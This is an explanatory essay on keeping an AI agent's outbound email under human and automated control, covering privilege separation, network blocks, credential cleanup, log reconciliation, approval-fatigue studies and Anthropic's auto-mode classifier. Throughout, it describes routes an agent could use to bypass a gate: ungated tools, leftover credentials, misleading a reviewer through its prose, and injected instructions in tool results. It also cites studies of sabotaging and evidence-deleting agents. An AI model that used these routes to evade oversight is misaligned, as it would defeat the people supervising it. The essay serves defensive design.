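SSH is a common way to log in to remote computers. A user can prove who she is by signing data with a private key, and for decades a helper program called ssh-agent, which contains no language model, has held such keys. *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026) specifies how other programs use it. A login program specifies a key and sends the data to sign, and ssh-agent returns a signature or a failure message, so the login program never receives the private key. A remote computer can also request signatures through an SSH connection without seeing the key.

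The user can also require ssh-agent to ask for her approval before every signature. If ssh-agent doesn't support a condition attached to a key, it must refuse to load the key. The data to be signed is hard for a person to interpret, so in practice the user can confirm little more than that she expected a login at that moment. With an email broker, the approver can make a more informed decision because she can read the message.

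Miller says the helper should honor a command to delete all its keys, even if a policy restricts the program that asks, because a user may need to remove them urgently. A message broker could similarly let any employee stop all sending, but allow only approvers to release messages.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied a similar separation inside OpenSSH, a free implementation of SSH. Its server used to keep full control of the computer throughout each connection, so one programming error could give that control to an attacker. They split the server into an unprivileged process, which handles all the network traffic, and a privileged monitor, which carries out the few operations that need special rights. When the server must prove its identity, for example, the unprivileged process requests a signature from the monitor and never receives the private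 key.

The monitor accepts only a short list of requests. The list changes as the login proceeds, and some requests work only once. If the unprivileged process makes a request that isn't on the current list, the monitor shuts down.

About 68% of the code, including outside libraries, then ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues therefore estimate that two thirds of new programming errors would no longer give an attacker those privileges, assuming that errors are spread evenly through the code. They also examined five known flaws and argue that the split would have contained each one. One was in an outside compression library, so reviewing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. The split required changes to about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and some 3,000 new ones. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds after the split, compared with 0.775 before.

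A message broker can use the same short list of requests and strict checks, but it has the same two limits. Provos and colleagues assume that the kernel's interface is secure, so a kernel flaw would defeat their design, just as it would defeat the separation between two containers. Their design also can't stop a compromised unprivileged process from opening local network connections, so they suggest adding an outside control.

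### Every message must pass the gate

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) argues that computer security is a question of completeness rather than degree. Computers at the time had controls against accidents, but a hostile user could alter the operating system to bypass or suspend them. Anderson's panel concluded that adding security to a finished system would not solve this.

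Saltzer and Schroeder call the corresponding design principle complete mediation. They say the system must check every access to every object, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For the firm, this means no message may go out unchecked while the broker restarts, someone restores a backup or a technician tests the mailbox.

A gate that covers 99% of the routes may stop far less than 99% of the harm. After the employee rejects an agent's email, the agent still has an unfinished task and may try any other tool that seems to help. It could then send the messages she rejected through the one ungated route.

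The firm will probably add its broker to an agent that already works, which is the situation Anderson warns about. The old mailbox password may still be in a settings file, and old connections may still be open. It is safer to start with a new environment that can reach only the broker and add what the agent needs than to search the old one for everything to remove.

The new environment needs to block network access and contain no usable credentials. Without the network block, the agent could still submit a stranger's contact form, because many forms require no password. If the network were blocked but a working credential remained, the credential could end up in the text of a permitted message, and the recipient could use it from elsewhere.

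### Blocking the network

A setting that directs an agent's web traffic to the broker is convenient, but it works only if every program in the environment applies it. Hartman draws on the example of products that companies use to control their staff's access to cloud services. Those products work better when the network blocks direct connections than when they rely on software on the user's machine to send traffic through the control point.

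When the agent's environment starts in Onyx Craft, the agent product Desai describes, a script sets the firewall to drop all outgoing traffic except connections to the proxy. The script also drops all traffic over IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, because rules for the older system don't cover it. It then verifies the rules before any of the user's code runs.

This firewall alone fails the trust-domain test, because someone who gained administrator rights inside the environment could change it. Onyx Craft has a second rule outside the environment, in Kubernetes, the software that manages its containers. Desai says this rule still blocks direct connections after such a takeover. But Kubernetes usually enforces network rules on the computer that hosts the containers, so the rule probably still depends on that computer's kernel. The firm could enforce the rule on a router or a separate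 firewall instead.

The agent also has to read websites and call its language model, which runs on another company's servers. Each permitted destination can receive text as well as return it, so the broker should forward reading requests too, and only to destinations the task requires. Onyx Craft's proxy also refuses requests to the organization's internal network and to the addresses where cloud computers obtain information about themselves, which can include credentials.

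Desai acknowledges that the proxy can inspect only web traffic. The firewall drops all other traffic, so the agent can't use ordinary mail protocols directly. If a task requires one, the broker should offer a function for it, and the firewall should continue to block the agent from using it directly.

Testing can reveal a gap in a block but can't prove that there are none. Anderson notes that when a team tried and failed to break into a military computer, the system's security was still unknown. The firm should still test regularly, and after every change to the network, by trying to reach a server the firm controls from inside the agent's environment without going through the broker.

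### Removing leftover credentials

The agent's program shouldn't have network access to the vault, permission to read secrets or access to files that contain them, according to Hartman. Credentials can also remain in places that belong to other software. The firm should check:

- settings files and environment variables, which are values the system passes to a program when it starts
- browsers and chat programs that are still signed in
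- saved passwords, old logs and backups
- other programs on the same computer that hold credentials in memory.

The firm should change the old mailbox password and cancel the old tokens, so that any forgotten copy stops working. Finding the password and deleting it isn't enough, because the agent may have copied it into a note or a log months ago. The agent can keep a credential that identifies it to the broker, as long as no other service accepts that credential.

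Outside services may also have access to the firm's accounts. Okta describes a breach of Drift, an AI chat agent that hundreds of companies had given access to their Salesforce customer records. In August 2025 attackers used Drift's tokens to copy data from more than 700 organizations. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare, a victim, didn't hear of the breach until 23 August. A broker at one of the affected companies wouldn't have prevented the theft, because Drift held the tokens. The firm should list every outside service that has access to its mailbox and remove those it doesn't need.

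### Tools that also carry messages

Some tools send messages as a side effect, which their names don't reliably show. To find them, the firm can check whether calling each tool could send anything the agent wrote, or trigger a notice, to someone outside the firm.

| Tool | How a message can leave | What the firm can require |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | invited guests receive the event's title and description | the agent creates events without outside guests |
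| Shared documents | people with access can read edits and comments, and may get notifications | the agent edits only documents that no outsider can open |
| Code repository | comments on a public project are visible to anyone | the broker holds each comment |
| Order system | a change of status triggers an automatic email to the customer | the broker holds status changes that trigger emails |
| File storage | a sharing link makes a file available to others | the agent can't create links |

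The order system is another route to the customer that would be easy to miss. If the agent marks order 4471 as refunded, the shop software may automatically notify Ms Marsh that her money is on its way, even though the agent hasn't called an email tool and the refund email is still waiting for approval.

Removing a feature is usually better than holding the messages sent through it, because each new kind of held message adds to the employee's work. Someone should also own the list, since a software supplier can add comments or sharing to a tool that had neither. The firm should review the list after updates and block new tools until someone has added them to it.

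### Comparing the logs

Hartman warns that some attempts may get past network controls, so the firm should also compare its sent mail with the broker's log, as Metere's check does.

Suppose the mail provider lists 412 messages sent from the firm's address on one day, while the broker's log lists 409. The firm matches them one by one, using the identifier the broker put in each email, because one missing message and one extra message would cancel out in the totals. All 409 log entries have a match, which leaves three messages to investigate.

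| Unmatched message | What the firm finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 11:20, to a supplier | the employee wrote it herself in the shared mailbox | gives her a separate address |
| 13:42, to a customer | the order system sent it after the agent changed a status | has the broker hold such changes |
| 03:15, to an unknown address | nobody can explain it | cancels the mailbox credentials, stops the agent and saves the logs |

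If the 03:15 message came from the agent's environment, both the network block and the removal of credentials have failed. If it came from an outside service with its own token, the agent may not have been involved. Some providers record which program or network address submitted a message, and that record would help the firm distinguish the two cases.

The firm should also remove the harmless causes, so that the normal difference is zero. If staff get used to three unmatched messages a day, they may not notice a fourth. The comparison should also run often. An agent that writes 400 messages a day could write another 400 before a daily check detected a fault, or about 17 before an hourly check did.

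The comparison is reliable only if the agent can't alter either list. If the agent can delete mail from the sent folder, the firm should use the provider's administrative log instead. Hartman requires the broker's log to be stored in a separate trust domain, where neither half of the broker can change or delete past entries. He also has each entry include a digest of the one before it, so if an entry is edited or removed, the digest in the next entry no longer matches. Someone who controlled the whole log could still recompute every later digest. To detect that, the firm can regularly copy the newest digest to another system.

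Saltzer and Schroeder doubt that recording breaches instead of preventing them works well on computers. Unlike a burglar who leaves visible damage on a locked filing cabinet, a skilled intruder can erase the traces.

The mail provider's log also shows only messages sent through that provider, so it won't include a form the agent submits on someone else's website. Blocked connections in the firewall's log can be a warning, because an environment that is supposed to contact only the broker should produce almost none. A blocked attempt may come from a harmless software update, but someone should find out which program made it.

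## How well people catch bad requests when they approve many

Even if every outbound message is held for approval, a bad one still goes out if the employee approves it without noticing the problem. She gets about 40 held messages a day, and nearly all are harmless. Her attention may decline as she answers one similar request after another, an effect called approval fatigue. In the most direct experiment on this, people reviewed computer commands instead of emails and were bad at catching the harmful ones.

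### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

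Of the 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table come from subtraction.

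| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, people stopped 6, or 5.2%. If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, people would have stopped about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too. Willison points out that the classifier still lets 11% through. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have reduced that only to 10.4%.

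### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells the alternative to manual approval, and it published these figures to explain why it was making that alternative the default. The article doesn't give the number of ordinary commands that the testers and the classifier stopped, which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every dangerous command. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic chose when to show the dangerous command. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group may have contained more careless testers. The drop from 17% to 5% would then overstate how much one person's attention declines.

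The testers weren't protecting their own work, and an employee who has to answer for a wrong refund might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Commands also take technical skill to read, while almost anyone can read an email. But a clearly dangerous command can be recognised from its text, whereas a promise of £85 looks the same whether or not the firm owes the money. The employee may know something about the customer that no classifier could learn from the message. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that people are indispensable because the model often can't read the facts that settle a decision. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this advantage of human reviewers.

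Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the monitoring may have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The nearest check is a browser game, and scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 40,000 plays of it. The players did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they expected threats in such a game. They did worst on commands with familiar names. They missed the threat 64.7% of the time in `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever command a project file assigns to that name. Across three commands of this type,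 they missed 52.5% of threats, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that steal data.

Developers can also miss harm in finished work. RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* summarizes a Northeastern University study of 107 developers, in which 94% of those without a monitoring tool failed to catch a coding agent's sabotage. Vaughan's *Coding with the Enemy* (2026) reports that 56% of the developers whose monitor flagged the malicious step still merged the code.

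### Studies closer to approving messages

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the study closest to the firm's situation. Eighty unpaid volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests involving email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, six of them on malicious requests.

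| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

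Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. At these speeds, reviewing 40 messages a day would take the employee about 22 minutes with the consequence screen and 11 with short descriptions, which seems worth the extra time.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 of the 113 participants had to allow or deny each of the agent's 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and this group blocked 59.6% of them. Only 7 of the 34 allowed a public post saying that the user was traveling, but 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call, so approving it isn't necessarily a lapse in attention.

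People may notice less when nobody asks them to approve anything. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 participants ordinary tasks to do with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent answered emails, leaked private information in a reply and deleted the evidence. Of the participants who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% later reported that something had seemed odd, or might have. This figure measures noticing, so it isn't comparable with a rate of rejected requests.

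In the two approval studies, 50% and 39% of requests were bad. Hossain and colleagues warn that when violations are rare, the main risk becomes habituation, where people respond less to something that keeps recurring. The firm's employee may see a harmful message only once in several weeks.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell. If one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all requests, which is almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. Distinguishing the two reviewers requires knowing which requests were harmful.

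The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But this doesn't show that they check plans for danger, because a user may reject a plan when she prefers another approach.

The 97% also excludes decisions that people no longer make. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off, and 49.5% of active command-line users have written a standing permission for shell commands. Most of these permissions are broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file problems involving agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. Some reports involved both.

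Experienced users turn off approval more often. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy reported that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. However, an email has already been sent by the time someone interrupts.

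The study also found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved. Involvement also doesn't mean that someone approved the action. The 0.8% of actions judged irreversible amount to about 8,000 of the nearly one million tool calls in the sample.

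### Habit, workload or earned trust

If an approver rejects fewer requests as time passes, she may have become careless, or the agent may have improved. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to distinguish these explanations using 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects. Among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because of a growing backlog.

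The changes stayed about the same size, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation, mainly because comments declined as approvals rose. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. They acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly.

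In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Their accounts don't establish how often this happens, but they show that people may approve repeatedly without trusting the agent more, which approval counts alone don't reveal.

### Older research on warnings, rare targets and alerts

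Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, showed variations of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to consent when the dialog resembled a software license agreement, which suggests that they were responding to a familiar format without reading the text.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate but 33% of Firefox's. They clicked through fewer than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and fake sites. People therefore don't dismiss all warnings at the same rate. A warning's design probably affects how often they dismiss it, although the two browsers also had different users and showed warnings in different circumstances.

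People can miss things because they are rare, even when looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The employee reviewing emails faces a similar temptation to decide quickly that nothing is wrong, although reading an email isn't a visual search.

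Doctors get automatic alerts when a prescription might be unsafe. A 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues found that clinicians had overridden about half of the alerts, and judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore result from poor alerts as well as from inattention.

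Some attackers send repeated login prompts until the user approves one. In September 2022, someone who had an Uber contractor's password did this, and the contractor eventually accepted a request on his phone. Microsoft later made number matching standard in its sign-in app. The user must type a number shown on the login screen into the phone. Someone who didn't start the login doesn't see the number, so they can't approve the request with a careless tap.

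Number matching would help the firm less. It stops people from approving a login they didn't start, but the agent really did make these requests, and the employee could copy a number from the approval page without reading the email. Asking her to type the refund amount might make her look at the most important figure. This is worth testing, but the login results don't show that it would work.

### A year of held messages

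The firm holds 40 messages a day, or 10,000 over 250 working days. If one in 500 is harmful, that makes 20 a year. If the employee caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, she would stop about 3 and the firm would send about 17.

Applying that rate to email is an assumption. The result changes a great deal with the study from which the rate comes.

| Source of the catch rate | Rate | Harmful messages sent, out of 20 |
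|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 19 |
| All of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 17 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 11 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence screen | 75.8% | 5 |

Volunteers with the consequence screen (the last row) also rejected 14.2% of harmless requests. At that rate, the employee would reject about 1,400 good emails a year to stop 15 bad ones. She would soon learn that her suspicions were nearly always wrong, and she would probably start approving more. A study in which half the requests are malicious therefore probably overstates how well people would catch bad requests in an office where almost none are.

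### Measuring attention with planted tests

The firm can't tell from its ordinary records which row of the table applies, because nobody knows about the harmful messages the employee approved unless someone complains. To test her, the firm can have the broker occasionally put a fake harmful message in her queue, such as a refund to the wrong customer, and record whether she rejects it. Airports test their staff similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags.

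The broker must never send a planted message, even if the employee approves it. The message's record needs a test mark that the broker always checks before sending and that the approval page doesn't display. The employee should know that tests occur, but not when. The firm should also count the good messages she rejects, since she could pass every test by rejecting anything unusual.

With one test a week, the firm would have about 50 results after a year. If she caught 80% of the tests, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a careful approver from one who catches 13.6%.

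Anthropic's experiment was a planted test, so there is good evidence that planted tests can measure attention. The evidence that they improve it is indirect. Fifty tests would raise the share of harmful-looking messages in the queue from 0.2% to 0.7%, and people find targets more reliably when targets are more common. But Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers still missed 30% of targets when targets appeared 1% of the time, so the firm should treat the tests mainly as a way to measure attention.

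### Fewer requests, pauses and better-placed checks

If people pay less attention as the number of prompts rises, limiting requests should help. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that none of the seven agent runtimes they measured limited approval requests within a run. The best evidence for a limit is the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, though uncertainty about who reached the later prompts weakens that evidence.

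The scripted-day experiment shows that fewer prompts don't automatically make people stricter. Participants who set standing rules in advance got 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% among those who decided on every action. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the participants' own rules determined which actions they saw. A third group, for whom a model handled the routine actions, got 10 prompts and approved 46.1%. The day had only 18 actions, probably too few for much fatigue to develop, so these results don't rule out a benefit from limiting prompts over a full working day.

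Messages over the limit should stay on hold until they expire.

None of these studies directly tests pauses, such as a ten-second delay before the Approve button works or a break after every 20 decisions. People made fewer mistakes with Hossain and colleagues' slower screens, but those screens also gave them more facts. People were faster with the consequence screen than with the full log and did no worse, so extra time alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. An employee can also spend a forced delay looking at something else.

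There is somewhat more evidence for interrupting people when a specific output looks suspicious. Li and colleagues found that 25.0% of participants noticed a problem when an alert stopped their work at a suspicious output, compared with 20.0% with a constant reminder and 8.6% with the notice at the start. Even with the alert, three quarters of participants noticed nothing. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the difference between 20% and 25% is weak evidence that alerts work better than a constant reminder.

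None of these studies tests whether routing a request to the responsible person helps. Expertise alone may not help, since participants with technical expertise noticed slightly fewer problems than the others in all three of Li and colleagues' groups. But those differences could be due to chance, and such expertise isn't the same as knowing the customer.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing anyone who approves many requests in a row, but they tested neither idea. Rotation would spread the workload, although a new reviewer may know less about each case. Auditing long runs of approvals would work badly at the firm, because even a perfect approver would often have them. If one message in 500 is harmful, there is a 67% chance that 200 consecutive messages contain no harmful ones.

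The firm could also ask the employee to review the agent's plan before it starts a task. Users' 39% rejection rate suggests that they engage with plans. Some evidence also supports checks at selected points during a task. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks at selected points reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But these figures don't show whether people caught more harmful actions. Plan review can catch a bad idea early, but the employee still needs to see the finished email, because an approved plan to refund customers for broken parcels wouldn't prevent a message that promises £850 instead of £85.

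## Which messages should wait for a person

In 90 seconds, the employee can read an email, open the order and glance at the complaint. At that rate, reviewing all 400 of the agent's daily messages would take her ten hours. Reviewing one in ten would take an hour, so the policy has to limit holds to about 40 messages a day that are worth her time.

At £20 an hour, 90 seconds of reading costs the firm 50p. If one held message in 500 is harmful, the firm spends £250 on reading for every harmful message that reaches her. Stopping one therefore costs £500 if she catches half of them, or about £1,840 if she catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. Holding a kind of message is worthwhile only if a harmful one would cost the firm more than it spends to stop one.

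A wrong delivery date would cost far less. So would mistaken £85 refunds, unless the agent got refunds wrong much more often than one time in 500. If the employee catches half the mistakes, checking refund promises covers its cost when about one in 85 is wrong. The firm can't know the agent's error rate at the start, so for the first few months it should hold every refund promise for review and count the mistakes, including those discovered later.

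### A policy for the firm's mailbox

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate as three checks in a fixed order. Rules that deny an action come first and override everything else. Rules that allow an action come next, and whatever remains goes to a person. The paper catalogs designs and doesn't test this one, but the order suits messages well because a person sees any message that nobody anticipated. A policy that lists what to hold and sends the rest would send that message without review.

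Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The firm can't recall any email, but it can repair some of the consequences. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. Damage also grows with the number of recipients. A new recipient adds risk because the agent may have mistyped or invented the address, or believed an impostor. Attachments can contain far more than anyone can read in 90 seconds. A promise of money or an admission of fault may bind the firm.

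The policy could look like this:

```
REFUSE if any of these is true:
    more than 50 people would receive the message
    it contains a password or a card number
    it contains the details of more than one customer

SEND if all of these are true:
    it has one recipient, at the address on the order record
    it uses fixed wording, filled in from the order system
    it has no attachment except that order's invoice
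    it promises nothing new

HOLD everything else
```

A message must meet every condition to go out without approval. A send rule that checked only the recipient would release a promise of an £850 refund as well as a delivery notice. Requiring fixed wording also means the broker doesn't have to recognize promises. It holds "We will put this right at our own expense", which contains neither a pound sign nor the word "refund", because the agent composed the sentence instead of using the fixed wording.

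| Message | What decides the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Order 4502 has left our warehouse", to the customer | fixed wording, address on the order record | send |
| An invoice copy that a customer asked for | the order system made the file, address on the order record | send |
| The £85 refund promise to Ms Marsh | free text that promises money | hold |
| A damage claim with photos, to the courier's new claims address | new recipient, attachments | hold |
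| A fire warning to 3,000 heater owners | more than 50 recipients | refuse, and phone the employee on call |
| Last month's order list, to a man who says he is the new accountant | many customers' details | refuse |

A refusal applies only to the agent. The employee can still send the fire warning herself, and she can send the order list once she has phoned the accountant on a number she already had.

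This calculation holds only if about 360 messages a day meet the conditions for sending. If only 300 do, the employee has up to 100 to read, which takes two and a half hours. In that case, the firm should write more fixed wordings, for example for return instructions, before it relaxes any of the conditions.

Hartman's CB4A sorts requests into three tiers. In tier 1, the broker takes under 10 milliseconds to approve low-risk requests that an administrator has authorized in advance and that fit the agent's usual behavior. In tier 2, which covers moderate risks and unusual requests, a person answers a notification. Tier 3, for destructive and administrator-level actions, adds the security-key check. The firm's "send" and "hold" correspond roughly to tiers 1 and 2, and the firm could use tier 3 for refunds above £500.

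But CB4A doesn't sort by message content. The delivery notice and the refund promise use the same mailbox and "send" action, and the agent sends both every day, so both could end up in tier 1. An administrator can limit the audience by narrowing a permission from all of Slack to a single channel, but no such setting covers a promise in the body of an email, so the firm has to apply its own policy to the text.

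### What "always allow" should cover

Approval screens often offer to remember an answer. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an approval card may let the user decline, allow one action, allow future low-risk actions through the same account, or always allow. Wang and colleagues warn that each click on "always allow" silently adds to what an agent may do. None of the 21 systems they examined had a principled way to reduce those permissions again.

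Suppose the employee has approved three damage claims and clicks "always allow this recipient" for the courier's claims address. She has damage claims in mind, but the permission restricts only the recipient, not the content. By itself, it would let the agent send the courier anything, including internal emails about switching to a competitor.

Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* has advice for users of dots, OpenAI's assistants that work between conversations. One of its suggestions is to tell the dot that approving one message doesn't give permission to send later ones. The rule is right, but as an instruction to a model it has the same weakness as Summer Yue's. The broker has to enforce the limits:

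```
SEND WITHOUT ASKING
    to            claims@courier.example
    what          damage claim form for one order
    attachments   photos from that order's complaint
    at most       5 a day, 40 in total
    expires       after 30 days
    granted by    the employee, with the date
```

This permission adds to the send rule but doesn't override the refuse rule, so a customer list still can't go to the courier. It expires automatically because people rarely remove a permission that causes no visible trouble. The employee should be able to see all such permissions in one place and cancel any of them immediately.

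According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user who has chosen to always allow actions on a website still gets a prompt before the agent downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. The user can view and revoke site approvals on a settings page. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a request on OpenAI's forum, a user who updates a project tracker through ChatGPT and approves every prompt asks for permissions limited to one action, to selected pages or to the next 30 minutes. A record of approving every prompt is a fair reason for a narrow standing permission, though someone who had stopped reading the prompts would have the same record.

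### Limits on totals

Checking messages one at a time can miss harm that builds up across many of them. Suppose the firm finds that refund promises are nearly always right and lets the agent promise up to £100 without approval, provided the customer paid at least that much. The agent then misreads a courier's notice and concludes that all of yesterday's parcels broke. It sends 60 promises of £85, worth £5,100 in total, and each one obeys the rule. The limit of 50 recipients has the same gap, because an agent can write to 300 people one by one, as the agents in AI Village did.

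Huang and Zhou recommend containing actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous" with nested limits, from a sandbox around the program to rate limits and budget caps. The firm's broker could keep running totals and allow at most £500 of unapproved refund promises a day, with no more than one promise per order. The totals must cover all the firm's agents together, since three agents with separate £500 limits could promise £1,500 a day.

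The broker should check the total and add the new amount in one indivisible step, as it does with a message's status. Otherwise, if two £85 promises arrive together when the total is £400, both could go out and bring the total to £570. The broker should add the amount when it allows the email, and leave it in the total even if the mail service's reply never arrives.

A limit that resets at midnight would let the agent promise £500 at 23:55 and another £500 at 00:05. Counting everything promised in the previous 24 hours prevents this. But £500 a day comes to £182,500 a year, so the firm also needs a monthly limit.

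If a message would exceed a limit, the broker should hold it instead of refusing it, because 60 parcels may really have broken. In the example, five promises totalling £425 go out, and the sixth waits for the employee. Her page has to show the running total and the five earlier emails, because the sixth email looks as ordinary as the others and without the total she would probably approve it.

### How an automated reviewer decides

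An automated reviewer can read every message, including those the policy allows without human approval. Claude Code's auto mode uses one. Ordinary rules first allow read-only actions and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control. A classifier, which is a language model with fixed instructions, then judges most other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services.

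The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't lead the classifier to a wrong decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. It removes tool results because they can contain text from strangers, and an attacker could plant instructions for the classifier there. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions. When Anthropic included only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

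The agent learns from tool results that a parcel broke and that Ms Marsh paid £85. Under this design, the firm's reviewer wouldn't see those results, so it wouldn't know why the agent was promising a refund or whether the amount was correct or invented. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in coding, where the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. The firm's broker could partly fix this by looking up the payment itself and giving it to the reviewer, as it does for the employee's page.

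The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information more carefully. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | Simulated data leaks missed, out of 1,000 |
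|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

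In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a manager's note to "look after Ms Marsh" could be mistaken for permission to refund her.

The firm could have the employee read the messages that the reviewer flags instead of blocking them. If the rates carried over to email, the first stage alone would flag about 31 of the 360 messages that the policy would otherwise send each day, adding 46 minutes of reading. Both stages together would flag one or two. But the rates come from coding work, so the firm would have to measure its own.

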